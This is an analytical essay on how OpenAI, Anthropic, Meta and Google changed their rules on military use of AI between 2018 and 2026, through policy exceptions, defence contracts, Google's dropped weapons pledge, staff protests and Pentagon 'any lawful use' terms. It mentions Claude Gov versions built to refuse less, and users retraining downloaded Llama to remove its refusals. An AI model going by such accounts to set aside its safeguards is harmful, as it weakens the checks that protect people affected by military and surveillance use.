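So the text did not stop Anduril from getting what it had asked for. Suchman had expected OpenAI to stay in the infrastructure around weapons, but the counter-drone work came very close to the weapon itself, so her prediction was, if anything, too cautious. Less than three weeks later, Nusca (2024) described OpenAI as a possible member of a bidding group with three established defence suppliers, in *Palantir, Anduril, SpaceX, OpenAI could partner to bid for U.S. defense contracts*.

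In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and it later made awards of the same size to three other companies. In its contract notice, the Pentagon asked for prototypes for both warfighting and administration. OpenAI gave gentler examples in its announcement, such as helping service members get health care, analysing programme and purchasing data, and defending networks. It said every use had to comply with its usage policies.

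All of OpenAI's examples easily comply with its usage policies. The warfighting uses mentioned in the notice might not, and neither side published enough detail to show whether the policies ruled out anything the Pentagon had in mind. Requiring all uses to follow the policies also protects less than it seems to, because OpenAI writes them and can revise them.

OpenAI revised its policies four months later, and the text became stricter. From 29 October 2025, the policies banned "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons". The January 2024 wording had not mentioned procurement. Read literally, the new rule would stop a Pentagon official from using ChatGPT to draft an order for missiles, the kind of paperwork OpenAI had been willing to support. The policies also allowed national security work with OpenAI's approval, but OpenAI listed that work separately from weapons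 and did not say that its approval could lift the weapons ban.

OpenAI's current policies, in force since 20 November 2026, allow it to grant particular partners exceptions to "otherwise prohibited uses". Its first example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI had first narrowed its ban for everyone, but it now has a wider ban with exemptions for listed customers, the method Anthropic had used since 2024. Ordinary customers now face more restrictions on weapons work than they did in January 2024, while the Pentagon has a contract for "all lawful purposes".

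### Anthropic keeps its bans and exempts agencies

Anthropic, by contrast, had no general ban on military customers to remove. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons, along with content that supported violence against people. It also barred businesses from using Claude for "battlefield management applications" and nearly all law enforcement. An army could still have used Claude for tasks such as planning food deliveries without breaking these rules.

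An intelligence agency would have had more trouble with the 2023 policy, which forbade businesses from gathering information on a person or group in order to track them, target them or report on their identity. Much of intelligence work consists of this, which helps explain why Anthropic made its first exception for intelligence agencies rather than the military.

A new clause in Anthropic's June 2024 usage policy let the company tailor its restrictions in contracts with "certain governmental customers". Later that month, Anthropic announced exceptions made under this clause for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, including work against human trafficking. They applied only to "carefully selected" agencies, which Anthropic chose and did not name. The bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons still applied to these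 agencies.

The exceptions were also limited to models at AI Safety Level 2, a category in Anthropic's safety framework for models that it did not think could seriously help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic would need to decide separately whether to extend the exceptions to more dangerous models.

Anthropic chose persuasive examples. Few people object to catching traffickers, and the company said that early warning of military activity could open "a window for diplomacy". But the same analysis of an enemy's preparations could also be used to strike first, and the government decides how to respond.

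The bigger difficulty is that the clause in the usage policy is much wider than the exceptions Anthropic announced under it. The clause does not mention foreign intelligence, and it applies to every restriction in the policy. Its wording in the November 2026 policy is identical to that of June 2024, so a reader who compared the two versions would conclude that the government exception had not changed.

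Anthropic's descriptions of the work did change. In June 2024 the exception was for analysing foreign intelligence. In June 2025 the company was offering national security customers "strategic planning and operational support". In February 2026, Amodei's list of the Pentagon's uses of Claude included operational planning and cyber operations. The 2024 announcement had kept the ban on malicious cyber operations, but Anthropic presumably does not regard the Pentagon's as malicious. Each step may have been sensible, and Anthropic's contracts may have contained careful limits throughout. But this widening happened without any change to the text that the public could check, which is the weakness Klyman had described.

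One change in the public text is harder to interpret. Anthropic's 2023 policy prohibited using weapons, but the equivalent line in the June 2024 version covers only producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing them. I would not infer much about Anthropic's intentions from this omission alone, and the June 2024 announcement said that the restriction on using weapons remained.

### Claude goes onto classified networks

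On 7 November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, that would give agencies with an exception a way to run Claude. The model would run inside Palantir's software on Amazon's servers, in a system with the Pentagon's Impact Level 6 accreditation. That level covers classified information up to one step below top secret, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024), and few companies hold the accreditation.

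The partners said Claude would search large volumes of data for patterns, speed up document review and help officials make decisions under time pressure. It would do this while "preserving their decision-making authorities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). Most of this is clearly intelligence analysis. Helping officials decide in "time-sensitive situations" goes a little further, because somebody then acts on the decision.

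Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, illustrated the benefits with an insurer that had used 78 AI agents, running on Palantir's software and Claude, to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. He said Palantir was now giving the US government the same advantage. This was a sales pitch, but it shows that the government was buying speed. Faster underwriting mostly saves an insurer money, while faster military planning also removes some of the time in which a person might have noticed a mistake.

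Anthropic then changed the model itself. In June 2025 its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced versions of Claude available only to people working in classified environments. Agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" already had them. Anthropic had built them using feedback from government customers, and they were better at the languages and documents those customers use. They also "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

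There is a good practical reason for Claude Gov to refuse less. An ordinary model may treat a document marked secret as a leak and decline to read it, which makes it useless to someone whose job is reading secret documents. Still, the 2024 exceptions changed what an agency was allowed to ask under its contract, and Claude Gov extended the government exception to the model's safeguards by changing how readily it would answer. Anthropic said the models went through the same safety testing as its others, but it did not say how much less they refused, or whether the difference was confined to the handling of secret documents.

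The Claude Gov announcement also gave no safety level for the new models, which left open whether the Safety Level 2 condition still applied. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter Level 3 protections as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them. If the new models were based on Opus 4, Anthropic may have dropped or changed one of the limits it had set in 2024.

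A month later Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would open Claude to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff, for research that included nuclear deterrence. Livermore designs nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude for weapons design. But the laboratory also does a great deal of other science, so it can use Claude without breaking the policy. Outsiders can't tell where the contract draws the line between weapons design and permitted research.

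Unlike OpenAI's policy in these years, Anthropic's demonstrably forbade things that government customers wanted. Law enforcement agencies felt stifled by its limits on surveillance, as Gizmodo reported in September 2025, and the Trump administration was annoyed. This dispute is probably the best evidence that Anthropic was not willing to waive every restriction, and its much larger dispute with the Pentagon five months later supports the same conclusion.

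### Meta makes an exception for America

Meta lets anyone download its Llama models for free and run them on their own computers. The licence comes with conditions, and Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* bans use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". This ban was as broad as OpenAI's old one, and more specific.

On 4 November 2024 Meta announced an exception to its usage policy for Llama, allowing use by US defence and national security agencies and the contractors supporting them. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Microsoft. Meta extended the exception to similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Some of the work was routine, such as Oracle's use of Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults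 sooner. But Scale AI, a data company in which Meta had invested, was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

Meta kept its ban on military and warfare uses in the licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, according to the copy held by ScanCode LicenseDB, an archive of software licences. A contractor that read only the licence would think defence work was forbidden.

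Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, based his argument mainly on competition between countries. He wrote that China and others were racing to build their own open models, that one open model would eventually become a worldwide standard, as Linux and Android had, and that democracies would be better off if that standard was American. He also wrote that governments should use AI in line with international law, but he made the countries using it responsible for this. In *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, Meyer (2024) thought the post was chiefly an effort to win acceptance for Meta's way of releasing models. Clegg used the phrase "open source" thirteen times, although the body that coined it does not accept Llama as open source, partly because the licence restricts how people may use it.

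Three days before Clegg's post, Reuters had published an embarrassing story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). It described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. The researchers had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a military tool meant to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. A second paper, from researchers at a state aircraft company, described using Llama to train jamming strategies for electronic warfare.

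ChatBIT showed that Meta's ban had failed to keep Llama out of a Chinese military laboratory, but there was little evidence that the model was important. The researchers had trained it on only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". They claimed that it beat some other models but did not explain how they had measured performance, and Reuters could not establish that anyone was using it. Meta also pointed out that the Llama model they had used was outdated and that Chinese companies were releasing open models of their own.

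The Reuters story may have affected how Meta presented the announcement in Clegg's post, but it can't have caused the policy. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* noted that Mark Zuckerberg had told investors the week before the post that Meta was working to get Llama adopted across the US government. That call took place on 30 October, two days before the Reuters story. Meyer added that nobody assembles so many partners in a couple of days.

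### Why the ban did not bind

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". This was true, but Meta could do almost nothing to stop such use.

When a customer uses Claude or ChatGPT, each request goes through servers that the developer or its partner controls, so the developer can block a reply or close the account. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, contrasted such closed models with Llama, which anyone can modify once Meta has released it. A downloaded model runs on the user's machines and sends nothing back, so Meta has no account to close. Meta can train a model to refuse military requests before releasing it, but a user can train the refusals out, and the Chinese researchers had to retrain their copy anyway to give it military knowledge.

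Meta's only remaining control is the licence, which it would have to enforce in court. It would first have to discover the breach. ChatBIT came to light because its makers wrote a paper about it, which a more discreet military laboratory would not have done. Meta would then have to sue an arm of the Chinese armed forces, presumably in China. Klyman noted that no court had yet tested the restrictions in one well-known family of AI licences and that few people had the job of enforcing them.

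Klyman also thought that such restrictions could discourage misuse without any enforcement, because most companies are not bad actors and will follow a clear rule. That seems right, and it means Meta's ban restrained American contractors much more effectively than the Chinese military. Lockheed Martin has lawyers who read licences, while the Academy of Military Science had evidently ignored Meta's. In November 2024 Meta lifted the ban for the Americans. The remaining ban mainly allowed Meta to describe other countries' military use as unauthorised.

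### The money in the same months

The table sets each change beside the company's financing at the time.

| Change or deal | The company's finances |
|---|---|
| OpenAI narrows its ban, January 2024 | OpenAI employees were selling existing shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which brought the company no new capital |
| Anthropic's government exceptions, June 2024 | Amazon had completed a $4 billion investment in March |
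| Meta's permission for Llama, 4 November 2024 | Meta was raising no outside capital for AI and earned about $62 billion that year |
| Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and Amazon, 7 November 2024 | Amazon announced a further $4 billion investment on 22 November |
| OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, 4 December 2024 | OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October, at a valuation of $157 billion |
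| Claude Gov, June 2025 | Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion in March, at a valuation of $61.5 billion |
| OpenAI's Pentagon award, June 2025 | OpenAI had announced a round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank, at the end of March |

The closest match is between Anthropic and Amazon. Amazon announced its second investment fifteen days after the Palantir partnership, from which it stood to gain both as a shareholder in Anthropic and as the owner of the servers. Anthropic had also announced its June 2024 exceptions in the same post as the news that Claude was available in Amazon's cloud marketplace for US intelligence agencies. A company whose rules forbid intelligence work could sell little there, so the policy change and the chance to sell were clearly connected.

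I find it harder to believe that Amazon's investment depended on the policy change. Amazon had finished paying for its first investment three months before the exceptions appeared. With the second, Anthropic committed to train its models mainly on Amazon's cloud and chips. That commitment was worth far more to Amazon than a share of defence work. Besides investing, Amazon seems to have served as a sales channel that made government customers easier for Anthropic to reach.

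The dates give very little evidence that financial pressure drove OpenAI's decisions. Opening the defence market might have slightly helped the sale of employees' shares in early 2024, but no money from that sale reached the company. The Anduril partnership came two months after a large funding round had closed, when OpenAI had less need to please investors than at any other time that year. The June 2025 award came eleven weeks after the SoftBank announcement, and OpenAI had just arranged to raise two hundred times the award's ceiling. The Pentagon's interest as a potential customer is stronger evidence that money was a motive in January 2024. Its task force on generative AI was already looking for uses, and The Information saw at once that OpenAI's new wording left room for work the task force might want to buy, such as writing code and interpreting data.

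Meta's case shows that a company can open its policy without needing capital and with little direct revenue at stake. Meta charged nothing for Llama, though it hoped to build a business around it. The Information reported that Meta advertised in late 2024 for a director to promote its AI to federal, state and local agencies, and that it put a former head of sales to small businesses in charge of a strategy for bringing Llama to market. But Meta's interest in avoiding regulation best fits the timing. Congress was considering a bill to allow export controls on AI models, which could have ended Meta's practice of releasing its model weights publicly. After the Reuters story, Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited ChatBIT as a reason to pass the bill. An American military that relied on Llama would have been a useful ally in opposing it.

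The three announcements of late 2024 fell within thirty-one days. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a TechCrunch report from the day of the Palantir deal, described a growing number of AI companies seeking defence customers "for strategic and fiscal reasons". Copying between rivals can't fully explain the timing, because Anthropic's announcement came only three days after Meta's, and Anthropic must have needed much longer than that to negotiate its agreement with two large contractors. The companies also had a common prompt in the national security memorandum that President Biden signed on 24 October 2024, which told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. Companies that had spent the year making their policies compatible with defence sales were in a position to respond to this demand.

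## Google's weapons pledge and the employees who defended it, 2018–2026

Unlike the limits set by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Google's limit on military work applied to the company itself as well as its customers. In June 2018 the company published a list of AI applications it would not design or deploy, including weapons. It removed the list in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to supply its Gemini models for classified military work.

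Google had made its pledge to the public, so no customer or employee had a contract to enforce. By breaking it, the company risked only its reputation and the goodwill of its staff. The pledge was therefore a weak commitment mechanism, an arrangement that penalizes a company for abandoning a stated policy or prevents it from doing so. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, Nolan (2026) quotes a researcher at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini, who said employees' leverage had never been very direct and came from "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that they were no longer worth it.

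### Project Maven and the principles of 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones, partly to help choose targets. Google supplied some of the AI. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the following month. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* puts the number of signatures at roughly 4,000. Google kept the contract but decided not to renew it. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reports that the company published its AI Principles on 7 June, days after confirming that decision.

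The staff had therefore won the dispute over this contract before Google wrote a general rule. The contract was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. That was very little to Google even then, so giving up the contract cost it little.

Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It said it would not build weapons, or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury to people. It also ruled out technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technology likely to cause overall harm, and technology whose purpose violated international law and human rights.

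It is unclear whether these rules would have prohibited Maven. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage doesn't injure anyone itself, but it may help someone else to do so soon afterwards. Lawyers could argue that Maven's principal purpose was to analyse images, or that it directly facilitated injury. Google never had to settle the question because it had already given up the contract.

### What the pledge left open

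In the same post, Google said it would keep working with governments and the military on cyber security, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. When judging other work, it would consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools or building something custom. Cloud computing, which means renting out storage, servers and standard software, easily passed both tests, because it is general-purpose and its principal purpose is not to injure anyone, whatever a particular customer does with it.

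Google used this freedom differently in 2018 and 2022. Former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the principles led the company to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. In December 2022, it won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract. The weapons exclusion had not changed, but the petition and resignations, only months old when Google dropped the 2018 bid, were by then more than four years in the past. Fear of another revolt may have restrained Google more than the wording of the exclusion did.

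Google's pledge faced a harder test in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal signed in 2021 under which Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. Google has said its work there is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". But *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes training materials, leaked to The Intercept in 2022, which showed that Israeli state departments, including the defence ministry, could use Google's full set of cloud AI tools, among them face detection and object tracking. Citing the New York Times and the Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group, Breese also writes that the ministry has used these tools to identify and surveil Palestinians.

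If that is right, the surveillance exclusion is more relevant than the weapons one, because it did not depend on a technology's principal purpose. Google could still reply that it had supplied general tools and that Israel had decided how to use them. According to Breese, however, the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. If Israel had used the services in a way that broke Google's pledge, which Google owed to nobody in particular, Google would have had to breach the contract to stop it.

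### DeepMind's terms of sale

DeepMind was an independent London laboratory until Google bought it in 2014. Turner writes that Google explicitly promised at the time that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, also describes this as a condition of the sale. Both accounts are secondhand, and neither explains who could have enforced the promise or how long it was meant to last. The founders were the natural people to insist on it, but they worked for Google after the sale.

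Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, later sought a stronger safeguard. According to Turner, he wanted to separate DeepMind from Google under a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis then relied on mutual trust and having a say in decisions. He doubted that a board would make the right choice under real pressure. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure with less transparency and worse incentives, including shares in the company.

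In 2018 DeepMind and its founders also signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, as did Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist. The pledge committed individuals as well as the company, and a signer who thought Google was supporting such weapons could resign.

By the end of 2025 the 2014 promise had no visible effect. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a staff service that ran on DeepMind's Gemini. Tom Lue, the vice-president for global affairs, told a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026 that the company was "leaning more" into national security work, according to TechSpot. Hassabis said he was comfortable with this and that it made sense to help democratically elected governments in areas such as cyber security and biosecurity.

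### The removal of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the 2018 principles.

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy AI with the principal purpose or implementation of injuring people | No exclusion |
| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy AI for surveillance that violates international norms | No exclusion |
| International law and human rights | Google will not build technology whose purpose contravenes them | Google will use oversight and due diligence to "align with" them |
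| Benefits and risks | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks, in addition to the exclusions above | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks |

Google kept its test of benefits against risks and its distinction between custom work and general-purpose technology, but it dropped the exclusions that had applied regardless of the test's result. Turner objects that weighing each case is not a principle, because a principle has to bind a company before a tempting case comes along.

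Hassabis and his co-author, James Manyika, gave their reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own principles, which companies could follow. They also argued that democracies should lead in AI, with help from companies that shared their values. The post did not mention that Google had removed its promises on weapons and surveillance, as AFP noted in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

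A week later, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis said that "our values and our intent has not changed". He said the situation had changed because many organisations now had large language models. This is a reason to think that Google's abstention would prevent less harm than before, but it does not make building a weapon less harmful. The argument about democracies supports working with the American military, which the 2018 principles already allowed in many areas. It doesn't explain why Google needed to stop ruling out surveillance that violates international norms, since Hassabis and Manyika said respect for human rights was one of the values democracies should bring to AI.

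In *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights focused on the human rights wording, where it thought Google had replaced a clear commitment with an "almost meaningless reference". It accepted that Google wanted to stay competitive but asked the company to justify the change and set out its new safeguards. It also doubted that current models were reliable enough to comply with the laws of war, which require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid undue harm to civilians.

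Senator Edward Markey and two colleagues wrote to Pichai on 19 February to complain that the new principles gave no guidance on which technologies Google would or would not develop (Senator Markey's office, 2025). They also asked whether any existing Google product could count as a weapon, and whether Google would consult its workers before developing AI that conflicted with the 2018 principles. The senators wanted answers by 7 March, but such a letter cannot compel a company to reply or restore a policy.

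### The protest of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter opposing a classified contract Google was negotiating with the Pentagon. The signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote that their closeness to the technology gave them a responsibility to prevent its "most unethical and dangerous uses", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). They asked Google to refuse all classified work, because the company could not see what people did with its models on networks cut off from the internet.

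Google amended its Pentagon contract the same day to give the military access for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. The letter later gathered around a thousand signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would keep doing so.

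The 2018 petition had attracted about four times as many signers as the 2026 letter, from a much smaller workforce. It had also asked Google to give up less. Maven was one small contract with a known purpose, while classified work was a whole category of government business, including uses that many employees would accept. Turner thought the 2026 letter drew the line in the wrong place, but he signed it because he considered it better than no line.

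Employees also had little time. Google had already started work on Maven when the petition began, and staff had weeks to press their case before the company decided whether to renew the contract. In 2026 the letter arrived on the day Google signed. Turner, who had campaigned inside the company for two months, learned of the deal at 11.45 that night from a group on the messaging app Signal. He says Google never announced it internally.

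### Why the staff had less power

Layoffs are a common explanation. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting across the industry had weakened employees and made it harder to organise. She thought companies wanted to move money into AI, which they hoped might replace engineers. Fear of retaliation also played some part, since a third of the letter's early signers asked to remain anonymous because of it.

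But in July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition to Pichai asking for protection from layoffs, with 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). More people signed it than had signed against Maven. Fear for their jobs may have encouraged them, and they may have felt safer with a union involved, but Google's employees could clearly still organise on a large scale. Layoffs also explain little about DeepMind, which has had none for years because its researchers are hard to replace, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). Google still signed after the April protest, in which DeepMind's staff were prominent.

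Turner thought the number of signatures was a poor measure of pressure on Google. He guessed that the company would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned but would care a great deal if it lost a few people it could not replace, perhaps even one. He focused on Dean, who had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons and helped lead Gemini. About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body. Hassabis sent it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment.

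Dean did sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Google's own contract with the Pentagon contained no binding limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance, and Turner infers from this that Dean never threatened to resign over it. Google may therefore never have faced the threat that Turner thought would work, although Dean could have pressed hard in private and lost. Dean left in August 2026 to found a company with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner acknowledges that nothing public connects his departure to the Pentagon.

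Restrictions on internal discussion explain more. Laura Nolan said that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, told Breese that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. When she posted news articles containing the word "genocide" in internal channels, Google deleted them for breaking a rule against "aggressive language". Turner got around the restrictions by noting who had reacted to his messages with a heart and writing to those people privately.

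The layoffs petition shows that staff could still collect signatures despite these curbs. But employees hear about layoffs even without a mailing list, while few learn of a secret contract unless someone tells them. The researcher who spoke to Fortune said many colleagues knew of neither the deal nor the letter. This is probably the biggest practical difference from 2018, when thousands of employees knew about Maven in time to oppose it.

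It also mattered that OpenAI and xAI had already signed. Google could argue that refusing would change little, although the same had been true of Maven, which another supplier had been ready to take over. Signing later also spared Google some embarrassment. OpenAI's deal had led to customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation, and its chief executive apologised for how the deal had looked. Google's terms received less attention, although legal experts told Fortune that they seemed even more permissive. The DeepMind researcher suspected that the company hoped people had moved on. If reputation is one of the two things that enforce a pledge, it does so poorly when a company breaks its pledge after its rivals have taken most of the criticism.

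Google had also seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic for refusing. In March, Turner warned Google's lawyers that if the punishment stood, the government could make the same threat against Google in every later negotiation. In another memo, he listed reasons to expect Google to give in, including its many government contracts and the antitrust cases against it. According to Turner, a Pentagon memo of 9 January had already set a deadline of 8 July for AI contractors to accept "any lawful use" terms.

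Fear of punishment is a better explanation for the contract's terms than for Google's decision to seek military work. Google had dropped its pledge a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, and Lue's "leaning more" remark came a month before the threat. A judge had also blocked enforcement of Anthropic's designation by the time Google signed, though the case was continuing. In March, senior managers were assuring Turner that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. If they were sincere, either they were mistaken about the company's leaders or something changed in the following weeks.

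Money probably made a difference too, because of Google's other military business rather than the price of this one contract. In 2018, Google could satisfy its staff by giving up a few million dollars in revenue and the chance of winning more. By April 2026, it was supplying Gemini to the Pentagon's workforce of three million on unclassified networks and had a share in the military's main cloud contract. Refusing this contract could have put that existing business at risk.

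### The drone contest Google left

On 11 February 2026 Google told the government that it was withdrawing from a weapons project. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build technology for directing swarms of autonomous drones by voice. The software would turn a commander's spoken word, such as "left", into instructions for the drones. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web.

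This is the best evidence that some limits survived the pledge's removal. A year after Google dropped the weapons exclusion, its reviewers apparently still objected to a project that the old text would probably have forbidden. Turner, a severe critic of the company, took the objection as a sign that Google's ethics review has a real effect on at least some projects.

The review seems to have followed the distinction between custom work and general-purpose tools, which had survived from 2018. A voice controller for drone swarms has an obvious use, so reviewers can weigh its benefits against its risks. They can't do that for a model on a classified network when they will never learn what people ask it to do. Google can therefore refuse to build a drone controller and still sell a model that helps someone else build one.

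Google also had fairly little to lose by refusing. The whole prize fund equaled about ten hours of Alphabet's capital spending in 2025, and Google withdrew two weeks before the Pentagon announced its designation of Anthropic. By giving resources as its reason, Google avoided making a new commitment. If it had said publicly that it would not build controls for armed drones, staff and critics could have held it to that the next time. The public learned of the review from a news report more than two months later, and Google remained free to enter a similar contest.

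### What protest still changed

Some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the Maven contract after protests in 2018, according to a March 2026 New York Times article that Turner quotes. Google researchers' support for Anthropic's lawsuits added to their concern that Google might back out again. Protests can therefore lose a company business by making it look like an unreliable supplier. This could discourage Google from taking military work, but it also gives executives a reason to show the Pentagon that they can overrule their staff.

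Resignations continued after the deal. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned with the words that became the headline of Collins (2026), *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Liguori stopped work the day after the contract became public and formally left in October. She also publicised a clause in her contract that barred DeepMind staff for life from criticising the company. In November an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. This was a real concession that may make future protests easier, but it did not affect the Pentagon contract.

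Some DeepMind employees in London are now seeking a union. In May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at the lab who voted backed the effort, though other staff had no vote. The employees seeking a union want Google to restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. If Google agreed, it would be making a promise directly to the staff, which it did not do in the 2018 principles.

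Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that a vote was coming soon. DeepMind holds that a recognised union could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not which contracts the company accepts.

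## What an "any lawful use" contract leaves of a company's limits

Google's April 2026 contract included the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon had been demanding from its AI suppliers since January. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, so a company's usage policy restricts the military only to the extent that the contract repeats it. OpenAI and Google both say their limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons still apply. Whether they do depends on a few sentences in the contracts, only some of which are public.

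### Where the demand came from

In an AI strategy memo sent to senior leaders on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) interprets this requirement as covering a company's technical safeguards as well as the contract, since a model trained to refuse a lawful request also limits the military.

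Most of the memo was about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a model might do something its makers and users did not intend. One of his seven lead projects was to build AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, so a company that signed after January had reason to expect that the military might use its models for combat as well as paperwork.

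Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, says the "any lawful use" clause came out of his talks with Anthropic. He took over the AI portfolio in August 2025 and thought the company's terms were too restrictive. In a podcast interview covered by SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he recalled asking the company about scenarios such as a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond. He said Anthropic offered an exception for the missile and then another for a drone swarm. Michael concluded that exceptions would not work because he could not predict everything the military might do with AI over the next twenty years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. His complaint about exceptions is reasonable, but a supplier can't predict those uses either, so it has reason not to agree to all of them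 in advance.

### The Pentagon's case

Michael's main argument is that a company makes policy without a democratic mandate when it adds its own conditions to the law. Congress writes the laws, the president signs them and agencies turn them into regulations, he told reporters in February. He did not object to safeguards in themselves, but he wanted them "tuned for military applications", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He thought it absurd for a company to sell AI to a military and then forbid its use for military purposes.

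The argument is strongest where Congress has legislated, as it has on wiretapping, and weaker for autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, found that only Pentagon policy specifically regulates such weapons. Where the Pentagon's own policy is the only rule, "lawful" largely means whatever its officials have decided to allow themselves, with little say from voters or legislators. Tillipman agrees with Michael that suppliers should not settle these questions, but concludes that Congress and the courts should settle them in public instead of leaving them to contracts.

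A company that declines to sell on certain terms also leaves the government free to buy from another supplier. In early 2026, however, Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and defence officials admitted that replacing it would be very difficult.

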